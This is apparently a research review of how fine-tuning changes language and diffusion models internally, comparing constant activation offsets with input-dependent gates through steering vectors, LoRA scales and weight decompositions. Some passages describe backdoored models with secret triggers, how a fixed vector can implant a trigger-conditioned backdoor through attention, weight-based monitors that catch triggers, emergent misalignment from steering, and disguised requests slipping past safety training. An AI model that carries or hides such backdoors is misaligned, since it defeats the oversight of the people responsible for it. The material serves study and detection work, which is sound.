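The agent did far better with the differences, even against a baseline with ten times as many prompts. The 91% is only for the broad topic; the agent recovered specific details much less often. Two later studies support the main finding. Blasi Núñez and colleagues reran the lens on three emergently misaligned Qwen models, where it earned an average grade of 3.55. Two newer methods that describe activation differences in words scored 3.18 and 2.67, and an agent that could only send prompts scored 1.80. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the two models' output scores for each possible next token instead of their internal states, and also found tokens that reflected the training, even on unrelated text.

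None of this gives a value for s. Patchscope and steering both rescale the average difference before using it, which discards its original size. An average over 10,000 texts can also be readable even when it is small compared with the typical individual difference. The choice of positions matters too, because in models whose input always begins with the same start-of-text marker, the difference at the first position is constant by construction. However, Minder and colleagues looked as far as the 128th position and found that later positions still had some information about the training, though generally less than earlier ones.

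They then tested whether the fine-tuned model made use of this direction. They ran the two models side by side on the same text. At every token, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's state that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the corresponding part of the reference model's state:

h_new = P h_ref + (I − P) h_ft

The matrix P projects a vector onto the direction of the average difference. Since Δ = h_ft − h_ref, the formula is the same as h_new = h_ft − PΔ(x). The replacement therefore removes everything that fine-tuning changed along that direction, including any part that varied with the input.

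They applied this to three small models, each trained on three of the false facts. All three models got worse at predicting the training documents. The Qwen and Llama models got better at predicting ordinary web text, while the Gemma model got slightly worse, by about as much as it did with control directions. The control directions came from differences between the reference model's states at random pairs of tokens.

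The improvement on web text is the most useful of these results for telling an offset from a gate. It means that fine-tuning changed the state along this direction even on unrelated text, and that the change did some harm there. A gate that opened only on the training topic would not have changed the state on that text. The test can't rule out a gate as well as an offset, because it removes both at once.

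The trace was slightly stronger when Minder and colleagues retrained three of the models by adjusting all the weights, so it is not a side effect of using LoRA either.

### Mixing in unrelated data

If the offset arises because all the training examples share a concept, adding examples without that concept should weaken the offset. Minder and colleagues tested this by keeping 40,000 false-fact documents and adding up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding one sample for every ten documents considerably reduced the readable traces. With one sample per document, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With two samples per document, text steered with the average difference was little closer to the training documents than unsteered text.

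With mixing, the trace in Llama 3.2 1B fell to the baseline at the lowest ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace and made the models learn the false fact less well. This makes the fading of the offset harder to interpret, because part of it may be due to the model learning less.

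Minder and colleagues also repeated the replacement test on the models with the most added text. The effect on the training documents was about half as large as before. This reduction is probably real, because these models had trained for three times as many steps and had moved further from the reference, which should have made any replacement more disruptive. The traces in these models were hard to read, but the remaining effect suggests that an offset may still be present when nobody can read it.

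For emergently misaligned models, adding ordinary chat data weakened the trace but left enough for the agent to beat the baseline with 50 prompts. It reduced the misaligned behaviour only slightly, and the choice of training topic affected that behaviour much more. Minder and colleagues also tried to block the offset by removing the five average directions from the model's state throughout fine-tuning. Substantial traces still appeared, presumably because other directions came to serve the same function.

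### Why narrow training is a poor guide to broad training

Most safety training happens alongside much broader training, so Minder and colleagues also compared the raw and chat versions of three models. The average difference was generally no more informative about chat tuning than the baselines. The only exception was one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where Patchscope returned seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition". Nobody can easily check whether those phrases are meaningful without the developer's training data.

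Vision-language models adapted to medical images, food photographs or satellite images were trained on examples that were less alike than the narrow ones but more alike than chat data. The traces were nearly absent in these models, but an agent that saw the differences and sent no prompts still did better than one that sent 50 prompts without seeing the differences.

In another test, Minder and colleagues deliberately compared false-fact models with the raw pretrained model instead of the chat model that had been fine-tuned, so Δ also included all the chat training. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before, so a few thousand steps of narrow training had left a clearer mark than all the chat training.

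Models with narrow fine-tuning are therefore a poor guide to what broad safety training does to a model's internals. A researcher who tests a method on them and finds a clear constant vector may have found an effect specific to training data on a single topic. Safety training on refusals alone may be more like narrow fine-tuning, since refusals share much of their wording, but the chat comparison doesn't cover that case.

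The chat result is good evidence against a large topical offset like the ones in the narrow models, but much weaker evidence that s is low. Chat tuning could add a constant vector with no recognisable topic, such as a general shift towards politeness, and a search for topical words would miss it. The lens also covers the opening tokens of plain web text, which lacks the template tokens where a chat-specific change is most likely to appear.

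### Measuring in the weights

All these measurements depend on the prompts, so they miss any gate that none of the prompts trigger. The weight change is the same for every prompt, and it determines which inputs the fine-tuned matrix treats differently.

Take one matrix with input z, and let ΔW and Δb be the changes that fine-tuning made to its weights and to its bias, the fixed vector that some layers add. If μ is the average input, the change in the output is

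ΔW z + Δb = (ΔWμ + Δb) + ΔW(z − μ)

The first term is constant and the second depends on the input. *BARRIER* (2026), which proposes a way of erasing information from a model, uses a split of this kind to limit how far a layer's output can drift. The constant share at this matrix is the squared length of the first term divided by the sum of that squared length and the average squared length of the second. A weight change produces an offset when it acts on what all inputs have in common. The offset still depends on the prompts used, because μ is an average over them.

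To find out what else the change responds to, researchers use singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece works like a rank-one adapter, where vᵢ corresponds to a, uᵢ corresponds to b, and σᵢ sets the overall strength. The pieces are ordered from largest to smallest, so the first few often account for much of the change.

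Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, applied this to safety training early on. Most of their experiments used a small transformer and an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with some material to perform it on. Certain combinations were unsafe even though neither part was unsafe by itself, as with the words "design" and "bomb". They first trained the model to follow instructions, then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning (which also trains the model away from the unwanted answer) to make it answer unsafe inputs with a special empty token.

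They took ΔW for the first MLP matrix in one of the last layers, with the instruction-following model as the reference. For each input, they took the vector z that entered this matrix at the last token before the answer and scaled it to length 1. They then computed σᵢvᵢᵀz for the 15 largest pieces. The squares of σᵢvᵢᵀz over all the pieces add up to the squared length of ΔWz, so each value measures how much its piece changes the output for that input.

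The values were close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. An offset would have given similar values for both. The contrast was stronger with DPO and with higher learning rates. When an attacker had disguised an unsafe request well enough for the model to carry it out, the values looked like those for safe inputs, as one would expect if a gate had failed to open.

Jain and colleagues found a related pattern in how activations varied around their average. After safety training, the single largest direction accounted for nearly 62% of that variation for unsafe inputs, by their measure, compared with 12% for safe inputs. This is consistent with a fixed direction v whose strength g(x) differs between inputs. It is not evidence of a constant shift, because it describes only variation around the average.

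They also set the weights directly to W + αΔW for different values of α. Raising α from 0 to 1 moved the activations of safe and unsafe inputs further apart. Raising it above 1 made the supervised model harder to attack and preserved its performance on safe inputs. If ΔW had acted equally on all inputs, raising α above 1 should have hurt performance on safe inputs too.

These experiments give clear evidence of a gate, but in a very simple setting. The artificial language has a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe, and the model refuses with a single token. Jain and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 500 safe and unsafe instructions, which also formed separate clusters. But they compared the pretrained models with the chat versions, so the change they measured reflects instruction tuning as well as safety training.

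### Looking for gates without knowing the trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the same decomposition to monitor real language models. They compared a fine-tuned model's weights with its reference model's and took the 20 largest output directions uᵢ from each of two matrices in every layer. Then they ran ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and recorded the highest and lowest alignment between its internal state and each direction. They flag a new prompt if its alignment with any direction falls outside the recorded range.

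They tested this on models with backdoors, which answered harmful requests when a secret trigger was present. The monitor had no triggered examples to learn from, but across nine setups it caught 93% to 100% of uses of the trigger the first time it appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. For three models trained to forget a subject, it detected 36% to 95% of questions about that subject.

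One of the backdoored models shows why examining the weights can help. When Zhong and Raghunathan looked for the main directions of variation in its activations, triggered prompts stood out if the data contained 313 of them but not if it contained 10. A direction computed from the weight change, without any triggered data, cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest. It was the twelfth largest in its matrix, so checking only the top direction would have missed it.

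The monitor doesn't measure g(x) directly. The reference model may already write along uᵢ, so strong alignment suggests, but doesn't prove, that the fine-tuned mechanism is active. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger before someone sends a prompt that contains it.

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They found directions related to solving mathematics problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Minder and colleagues could read little from the average difference after broad training of this kind. The two results are compatible if broad training makes many changes that each respond to particular inputs and largely cancel or shrink in the average. But every direction has some texts that score highest on it, so finding such texts is weak evidence by itself. Zhong and Raghunathan confirmed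 some of the habits in the models' behaviour and traced some to OLMo's public training data, which makes those cases more convincing.

A direction that responds strongly to harmful requests may not be specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the largest directions vᵢ from the weight change of safety training with a random selection of directions from the same change and with directions from a random matrix. It concludes that safety subspaces are not linearly distinct. Any study that uses the projection method should include controls like these, because other kinds of training may use the same directions.

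### Reading the scale of an adapter

Rank-one LoRA makes this measurement much easier. The adapter adds b(aᵀz), so the vector b cancels out of the constant share:

s = (E[aᵀz])² / E[(aᵀz)²]

Computing s takes only one number per token, the scale aᵀz. In the toy examples, the offset has a scale of 1 on both ordinary and weapons requests, the gate has scales of 0 and 3, and the offset with a gate on top has scales of 1 and 4. If 10% of requests are about weapons, s is 1 for the offset, 0.1 for the gate and 0.68 for the combination. A scale that switches between −1 and +1 about equally often has an s near 0 even though it is never close to zero, so plotting the values is useful too.

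Ward and colleagues describe their rank-one adapter for reasoning as a measurement device. Their results suggest checking which scales affect the output, because a scale can vary sharply with the input and still have little effect on the output. They switched off each of the adapter's 448 components in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Components in the middle and later layers had the largest effect, and those in MLPs had more effect than those in attention. With all the adapter's MLP components switched off, the adapted model did worse than the original on one of three benchmarks.

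The second precaution is to look at combinations of scales. Ward and colleagues found single scales about as hard to interpret as ordinary MLP neurons, with only 22% having one clean meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features of which only a few are active at a time, on all 448 scales together, and 62% of its features had one clean meaning. A gate may therefore exist as a pattern across several adapters and be hard to recognise in any one of them.

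In an emergently misaligned model, the scale could show whether the adapter pushes towards misalignment on every prompt or mainly near the training topic, but such readings need caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to be misaligned and then aligned again, tracking both behaviour and LoRA weights. Earlier work had reported sudden changes in the adapter when misalignment appears, but they found that these changes did not consistently match the misaligned behaviour. The apparently rapid return to good behaviour also largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. An adapter's scale could likewise follow length or format, so matched prompts and answers should have similar lengths.

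The other study, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), suggests that an adapter may not represent other ways of training on the same data. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, and the model became broadly misaligned with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the average change in the model's internal state and a direction associated with misalignment was +0.17 for a rank-one adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Both values are small, but the signs differ, and none of the LoRA ranks tested gave a negative value. By contrast, both kinds of training left similar traces in the false-fact models of Minder and colleagues. Determining whether an adapter's scale is informative about a fully fine-tuned model therefore requires measuring Δ in both, case by case.

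## Testing whether a constant vector can stand in for fine-tuning

Measuring Δ(x) shows how much of the internal change is constant, but not whether the constant part causes the new behaviour. In the replacement test for this, the investigator freezes the reference model, adds one fixed vector to its internal state on every input, and checks whether it behaves like the fine-tuned model. Later sections apply the test to DPO and to models that follow misleading hints.

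### How to run the test

The result depends on where the vector goes. Adila and colleagues compared small changes to an MLP's weights with small shifts in its activations. A shift before the MLP has to pass through the MLP's existing output matrix, so it can't reproduce a change to that matrix. A shift after the MLP can, and a shift after the whole layer can also cover changes in attention. A failure at one place therefore doesn't rule out success at another. (Their own adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average, but those shifts could depend on the input, so the result isn't evidence for a constant.)

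There are three common ways to get the vector:

- Extract it, usually by averaging the activation differences between the two models.
- Train it on the fine-tuning task, with all the model's weights frozen.
- Fit it so that the reference model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model.

Adding an extracted vector tests whether the average shift that fine-tuning made is enough to produce the behaviour. Training or fitting a vector instead searches over all possible constants, so it may find one that works even if fine-tuning built a gate.

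The investigator can then compute the share of the fine-tuning effect that the vector recovers:

R = (score with vector − reference score) / (fine-tuned score − reference score)

R is 1 when the vector produces the whole effect and 0 when it produces none. R should be computed separately for prompts like the training data and for held-out prompts that test the same behaviour in a new form. On unrelated prompts, the two models often score about the same, so the denominator is close to zero and it is better to compare the raw scores.

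Prompts unrelated to the trained behaviour are the most likely to expose a gate. The model that Xue and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning refused 92% of harmful requests but no school maths problems. A constant vector strong enough to reproduce the 92% refusal rate would pass the test only if the model it was added to still answered the maths problems, which testing on harmful requests alone would not show.

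As a control, random vectors of the same length show how much a disturbance of that size alone changes the score. A vector from a different fine-tuning task is a stricter control, because it also points in a direction that affects the model's output.

The strength of the vector needs checking too. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, averaged the activation differences between a narrowly fine-tuned Qwen model and the original, then added three times that average to the original model's activations. The steered model misbehaved more often than the fine-tuned one, sometimes on requests that the fine-tuned model refused. At higher strengths, misbehaviour became less common as the output broke down. The vector clearly promotes misbehaviour, but a steered model that overshoots is a poor replacement for the fine-tuned one.

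One solution is to compare methods at equal levels of damage. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) adjusted each method's strength until its answers received a chosen coherence score from a judge model, then compared how well each method produced the target trait. A replacement test should match the level of damage in the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning made the answers less varied, a good replacement should make them less varied by the same amount.

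### Constant vectors and out-of-context reasoning

Wang and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 12B to explain out-of-context reasoning, in which a model applies what its training examples jointly imply to questions unlike any of them. They used four tasks:

| Task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Always choose the risky option, or always the safe one | Describe its own attitude to risk |
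| Functions | Predict the outputs of a function known only by a random codename | Describe the function in words or code |
| Locations | Give distances and directions from a city known only by a codename | Name the city and answer questions about it |
| Backdoor | Choose the risky option if a trigger is present, and the safe one otherwise | Report that it has a backdoor |

They trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on the MLPs of every layer, and separately on one layer at a time. The single-layer adapters changed only the MLP's output matrix. The best layer was 22 for risk, 2 for the function 3x + 2, and 15 for the city of Tokyo. On the risk task, the best single-layer adapters did as well as the all-layer adapters. On functions and locations, the all-layer adapters almost completely failed the out-of-context test, probably because they overfitted, while some single-layer adapters passed.

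The vectors that a single-layer adapter added were nearly parallel, so Wang and colleagues extracted one direction from them. They either took the first principal component (the main direction along which the vectors varied) or scaled the vectors to equal length and averaged them. They set the extracted vector's length to the adapter's average output along that direction. On the function task, adding this vector unconditionally worked in early layers, but the results varied more than the adapter's and were worse overall.

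Wang and colleagues also trained vectors directly, and these matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except the backdoor. They suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk, and that many of its later computations use them. Pushing the model towards such a concept improves its training answers and also changes its answers to questions that training didn't cover.

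Some of the vectors support this explanation. The output words whose directions most closely matched the safety vector from layer 22 included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The closest matches for the Tokyo vector had no recognisable connection to Tokyo.

Different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2025) found that a directly trained safety vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the one extracted from the adapter, as described in *Interim research report: Mechanisms of awareness*, an earlier account of the work on risk. On the function task, Wang and colleagues got dissimilar vectors just by changing the random seed. A trained vector whose direction differs from that of the average difference is therefore weak evidence against a constant offset. Even if a trained vector works, it may not point in the direction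 that fine-tuning moved the model.

### How constant the adapters were

Wang and colleagues compared 40 vectors for each adapter, or 780 pairs, but the vectors come from only two passages. The comparison would miss a gate that opened on some third kind of text. It also left out the backdoor task, where a gate was most likely.

The constant share can be low even when every absolute cosine is 1. For example, if an adapter adds v, 5v and −2v at three tokens, every pair has an absolute cosine of 1, but the constant share is only 0.18. Engels and colleagues partly address this problem for the risk task by measuring signed cosines at about 90 tokens of a passage on poetry. All except those involving the first token were close to 1, so the added vector didn't reverse direction across the other tokens, though its size could still have varied.

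The fixed vector that Wang and colleagues trained reaches Gemma's residual stream at slightly different strengths on different inputs. They added it to the MLP output before Gemma normalises that output and adds it to the residual stream. Normalising divides the combined output by its size, which varies with the text.

A larger limitation of the function and location results is that Wang and colleagues added the trained vectors only at the tokens of the codename, such as "City 12345". The shift was therefore g(x)v, with g set by hand to 1 on the codename and 0 everywhere else. These results show that one direction is enough once something else determines where to apply it. The risk task is a better test of a constant vector because there they added it at the last token before the answer, whatever the question.

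Principal component analysis can also miss a constant vector, because most software subtracts the average before looking for the main direction of variation. If an adapter added exactly the same vector everywhere, this subtraction would remove it and leave only noise. The method works when the adapter adds a common direction with varying strength, but then the offset is not constant. The plain average is therefore safer for this test.

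Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the test to other models and tasks. They trained rank-one adapters on single layers, then replaced each adapter with a vector. One task trained a model to write insecure code. The other trained a model to get its conversation partner to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". The scores give the share of answers in which the model correctly described what it had learned:

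| | Risk | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one adapter | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Extracted vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Bozoukov and colleagues also ran a control experiment, which showed that vectors from one fine-tuning task don't produce high scores on another. They trained the same Qwen model separately on risk and on insecure code, then swapped the vectors. The risk vectors scored only 0.18 to 0.22 on the code questions, and the code vectors scored about 0.1 on the risk questions.

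However, nearly all the test questions were about the trained behaviour, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code, and many required a one-word answer. A vector that made "insecure" more likely in any context would score well on them. Engels and colleagues found some support for this explanation on the risk task, where the results changed little when they rewrote the questions without the word "you" so that the model no longer had to describe itself. The vector seems to push the model towards risk in general. The high scores don't show that a steered model matches the fine-tuned one on unrelated prompts.

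### How a constant vector can produce a backdoor

Surprisingly, a constant vector can reproduce a backdoor. Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, and the model chose the risky option with the trigger and the safe option without it. Both the vector and the adapters reached an accuracy of about 1.0 on new examples of the same kind.

Neither method passed the out-of-context test, which checked whether the model could report that it had a backdoor. Both did worse than the original model. Because the LoRA adapters failed too, this result doesn't show that a vector is less capable. Engels and colleagues had found that models without the backdoor reported one at least as often as models that had it, so the questions may not have measured self-knowledge in a model of this size.

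The likely explanation for the conditional choices is attention. An attention head passes information to the last token in four steps:

1. It computes a query from the last token's state, and a key and a value from every token.
2. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score for each token.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, in proportion to the exponential of each score.
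4. It averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the last token's state.

Let W_Q be the matrix that computes the query, k_j the key of token j, and d the number of entries in a key. Leaving normalisation aside, adding a fixed vector x to the last token's state changes the score of token j by

(W_Q x)ᵀk_j / √d

The change to the query, W_Q x, is the same on every input, but the key varies. Their dot product therefore acts as an input-dependent gate, like aᵀz in a rank-one adapter, except that this gate comes from the frozen attention head.

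Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each with a score of 0, so each has a weight of 0.10. One of them is the trigger. Its value points towards risk with size 1, and the other values have no effect on risk. The added vector raises the trigger's score to 5 and leaves the others at 0. The trigger's weight becomes

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) ≈ 148 / 157 ≈ 0.94

| Prompt | Vector added? | Weight on the trigger | Push towards risk from this head |
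|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With trigger | Yes | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Without trigger | No | none | 0 |
| Without trigger | Yes | none | 0 |

Without the trigger, the same vector finds nothing to read. No key matches the altered query, so the weights stay as they were.

The model also had to become safer without the trigger. The vector could do this directly if it included a push of 0.4 towards safety. The net change would then be 0.4 towards safety without the trigger and 0.84 − 0.4 = 0.44 towards risk with it. A phrase that resembled the trigger might partly open the gate. For example, if its key raised the score to only 2.5, the weight would be 0.58.

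To test the role of attention, Wang and colleagues ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries with those from the original model, from a chosen layer onward. When they replaced the queries in all layers, the backdoor stopped working, so the vector must change the queries to have its effect.

The experiment doesn't show which heads matter, or that the trigger's values point towards risk. Replacing only the trigger's keys or values would test the rest of the explanation. Wang and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

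The method may also have limits. When Engels and colleagues required the model to behave normally without the trigger, instead of choosing the safe option, accuracy on new examples was much worse. This might be harder to achieve with a constant vector because the vector's direct effect would have to cancel out on every prompt without the trigger. Normal behaviour may also be harder to learn than a fixed rule, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

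An investigator who measured Δ(x) only at the layer where the vector is added would get a constant share of 1 and might conclude that the model had no backdoor. But a constant Δ(x) at one layer is weak evidence that the resulting behaviour is constant.

### Reinforcement learning on maths problems

The training data in these tasks all pointed towards one concept, so a single vector was a plausible replacement. Learning to solve maths problems looks less suitable. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, tested it by adding one trainable vector after every layer and freezing everything else. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding a response if it gave the correct answer in a marked box. They compared the results with reinforcement learning on all the weights and on rank-4 LoRA adapters, using two sets of maths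 problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when training and test problems came from the same set:

| Model and problems | Before | All weights | Vectors | LoRA | Share recovered by vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 92% |
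| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 92% |

The vectors recover at least 80% of the gain in every row. Some of that gain probably comes from learning the answer format, especially for the models that started near zero, because a correct answer outside the box received no credit. The Instruct model is a fairer test because it already solved many problems in the required format, and the vectors recover nearly all of its gain too.

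LoRA usually did better where the vectors fell short. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's finer control over what it adds to the residual stream. That may be right, but a rank-4 adapter also has far more trainable parameters than the vectors. Only a comparison with an adapter that has as many parameters as the vectors could show that LoRA did better because its output depends on the input.

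A follow-up study, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a vector at just one layer. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks, with answers sampled at random from the model's output probabilities except where noted:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Original model, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
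| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on all weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

One vector recovers almost 90% of the gain from fine-tuning in both models, but the baseline makes that gain look larger than it is. Without any training, always picking the most likely token gives about a third of the gain in Qwen and two thirds in Llama. Much of the vectors' effect may come from making answers that were already likely even more likely.

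The last-layer vector in Qwen mainly makes the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Putting "To" at the start of the original model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step".

This constant also has a conditional effect, and the effect does not require attention. The vector raises the score of "To" by the same amount at every position, but the change in probability depends on the scores of the other words. If the vector adds 2 to the score of "To" and leaves the other scores unchanged, a probability of 20% becomes 65%, while 0.1% becomes only 0.7%. The word therefore appears where it was already plausible, mostly at the start of an answer.

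*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also measured how the effect of a constant vector changes as it moves through the network. In Qwen, the resulting shift at the next layer pointed in a similar direction for every token, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the mean shift. The similarity then fell, though it stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the output. This supports the earlier point that an offset becomes input-dependent in later layers.

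The researchers trained the vectors from scratch on the reward, so these experiments show that a constant vector is enough to earn most of the reward. They don't show that ordinary reinforcement learning adds a constant vector, because training all the weights could reach the same score in a different way.

### Reinforcement learning in image and video generators

Meral and colleagues addressed this gap by fitting vectors to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or video over a series of steps. Other researchers had already trained these models with reinforcement learning to render text, combine objects correctly or produce images that people prefer.

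They added fixed vectors to the output of every layer in the original model, and trained them to match the fine-tuned model's prediction at each step. The reward played no part in the fitting. The vectors could differ between layers, between the early and late steps, and between image and text tokens, and most of the models also had separate vectors for the passes with and without the prompt. They didn't depend on what the prompt said. The table compares them with the plain average of the activation differences:

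| Fine-tuned model | Gain recovered by average difference | Gain recovered by fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, human preference | 61% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text rendering | 22% | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, combining objects | 12% | 96% |
| FLUX.1, human preference, all weights trained | 79% | 96% |
| Wan2.1 video, human preference | 59% | 112% |
| Wan2.2 video, visual puzzles | 61% | 90% |

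Results were similar for two other image models, where fitted vectors recovered 90% and 95% of the gain. For video, Meral and colleagues tested six fine-tuned models but could use only the two that had clearly improved on the chosen reward.

The image-model experiments included several checks that the work on language models lacks. Random vectors of the same length as the fitted ones lowered the preference score by 4.7 points, while the fitted vectors raised it by 1.4. The fitted vectors also did similar damage to variety as training for human preference. Training reduced the variation in colour to 55% of its original level, and the vectors reduced it to 54%. The variety of images for a single prompt fell to 52% in both cases.

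The steered and fine-tuned models also tended to succeed on the same prompts. On the task of combining objects, Meral and colleagues tested the steered model on cases that the original model had failed and the fine-tuned model had solved. The steered model solved 91% of them. The fine-tuned model itself solved 93% when it started from different random noise, so 91% is close to the most agreement we could expect. This overlap is stronger evidence than similar average scores, which two models can reach by solving different problems.

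A fixed vector can help a model write a requested phrase because the frozen network combines the vector with the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, image tokens draw on both image and text tokens through attention. Let m be the share of its attention that an image token gives to the text. If every text key moves by the same vector δ, and the image token's query q and the image keys stay fixed, the new share m′ satisfies

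m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) × exp(qᵀδ / √d)

By the same rule, the trigger's odds in the ten-token example start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by e⁵ gives about 148 to 9, or a weight of 0.94. In the image model, the multiplier depends on q, so the same δ changes each image token's attention by a different amount.

The rule also predicts that a constant will have no effect when a token can attend only to the text. Adding the same vector to every text key shifts all of that token's attention scores equally, so its attention weights don't change. Wan2.1 works roughly this way, and adding a constant to the key input alone recovered none of the gain from fine-tuning.

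To trace how the gains arise in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Meral and colleagues replaced the text representations that the image tokens attend to with those from the original model. The vectors then kept only 21% of their gain in text rendering and 10% of their gain in human preference, while the fine-tuned models kept 26% and 24% of theirs. The vectors and fine-tuning therefore seem to act largely through the same part of the network.

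### Why a good replacement may not describe the training

These results are strong evidence that a constant is enough for most of the gain, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning added one. For text rendering, the direction that works best is almost unrelated to the average direction in which training moved the model. The average difference recovered just 22% of the gain, while the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to it kept 96% of their benefit.

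In a more direct test, Meral and colleagues averaged the change that each adapter made at every layer and added only that average to the original model. This closed 62% of the squared gap between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions for human preference, but only 31% for text rendering. Much of the adapters' change therefore depended on the input, even though a constant could reproduce most of its effect on the reward. Meral and colleagues claim only that the vectors are sufficient, not that the fine-tuned models depend on them.

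A fitted vector can also match changes that have nothing to do with training. In a control experiment, part of each trained adapter was replaced with random numbers, scaled to change the model's predictions by roughly as much, and vectors were then fitted to the result. The vectors reduced the mismatch by 44% and 33% for the two random adapters, compared with 86% and 69% for the trained ones. A constant therefore matched the trained changes unusually well, but a 40% reduction reported without this control could reflect something that almost any weight change would produce.

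A fair test of whether input-dependence helps compares the constant vectors with a LoRA adapter that has the same number of trainable values. Meral and colleagues detected no difference between the two on five image models and one of two video models. On the other video model, the adapter did worse.

Constant vectors fell short when training had to teach something new. Meral and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach FLUX.1 the faces of six fictional people, then fitted vectors to the results. The vectors recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in facial likeness, compared with 81 to 91% for adapters of the same size. They captured a person's general appearance but often got the face wrong. This fits the idea that a constant mostly brings out what a model can already do, although the comparison changes both the content and the training method. The results don't cover DPO, because none of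 the models were trained with it.

### Where a variable strength does better

A constant can also fail because it acts equally strongly on every token. Heyman and Vandeputte compared constant steering with a version that learns how strongly to act on each token. For a token with state h, they add

α · ReLU(wᵀh + b) · v

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The method is a gate in the sense used here, and it learns the direction v, the detector w and the threshold set by b, while the experimenter chooses the overall strength α.

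The goal was to reproduce the effect of a prompt, such as an instruction to be sycophantic, which shifts the model's state strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The tests covered three personality traits, with strengths set so that both methods gave equally coherent answers. At a single layer, the input-dependent gate beat the constant vector in all three models tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, the trait score was 91 with the gate and 79 with the constant vector. When vectors were added at every layer, the differences almost disappeared, and both methods scored 96 or more.

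Instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, showed a larger difference. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each model followed, when the steering method had learned to make the right responses more likely:

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| Constant, one layer | 12 | 11 | 19 | 13 |
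| Gate, one layer | 63 | 55 | 63 | 66 |
| Constant, all layers | 62 | 37 | 69 | 50 |
| Gate, all layers | 69 | 69 | 61 | 72 |

At one layer, the constant barely improved on no steering in three of the four models, while the gate raised all four above 50%. Using constants at every layer worked much better, and in Mistral it beat the gate. Small differences in the table mean little because the coherence scores weren't equal. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the all-layer gate scored 82 for coherence and the all-layer constant scored 94.

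Constants added at every layer may again work well because the frozen network turns them into something more selective. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the internal shifts from steering with those from a real prompt in Llama 3.2 3B. At the layer where they added a single constant, the steered state was further from the prompted state than the unsteered state was, but it became closer in later layers. A vector can therefore produce the right behaviour while matching the prompt's effect poorly at the layer where it is added.

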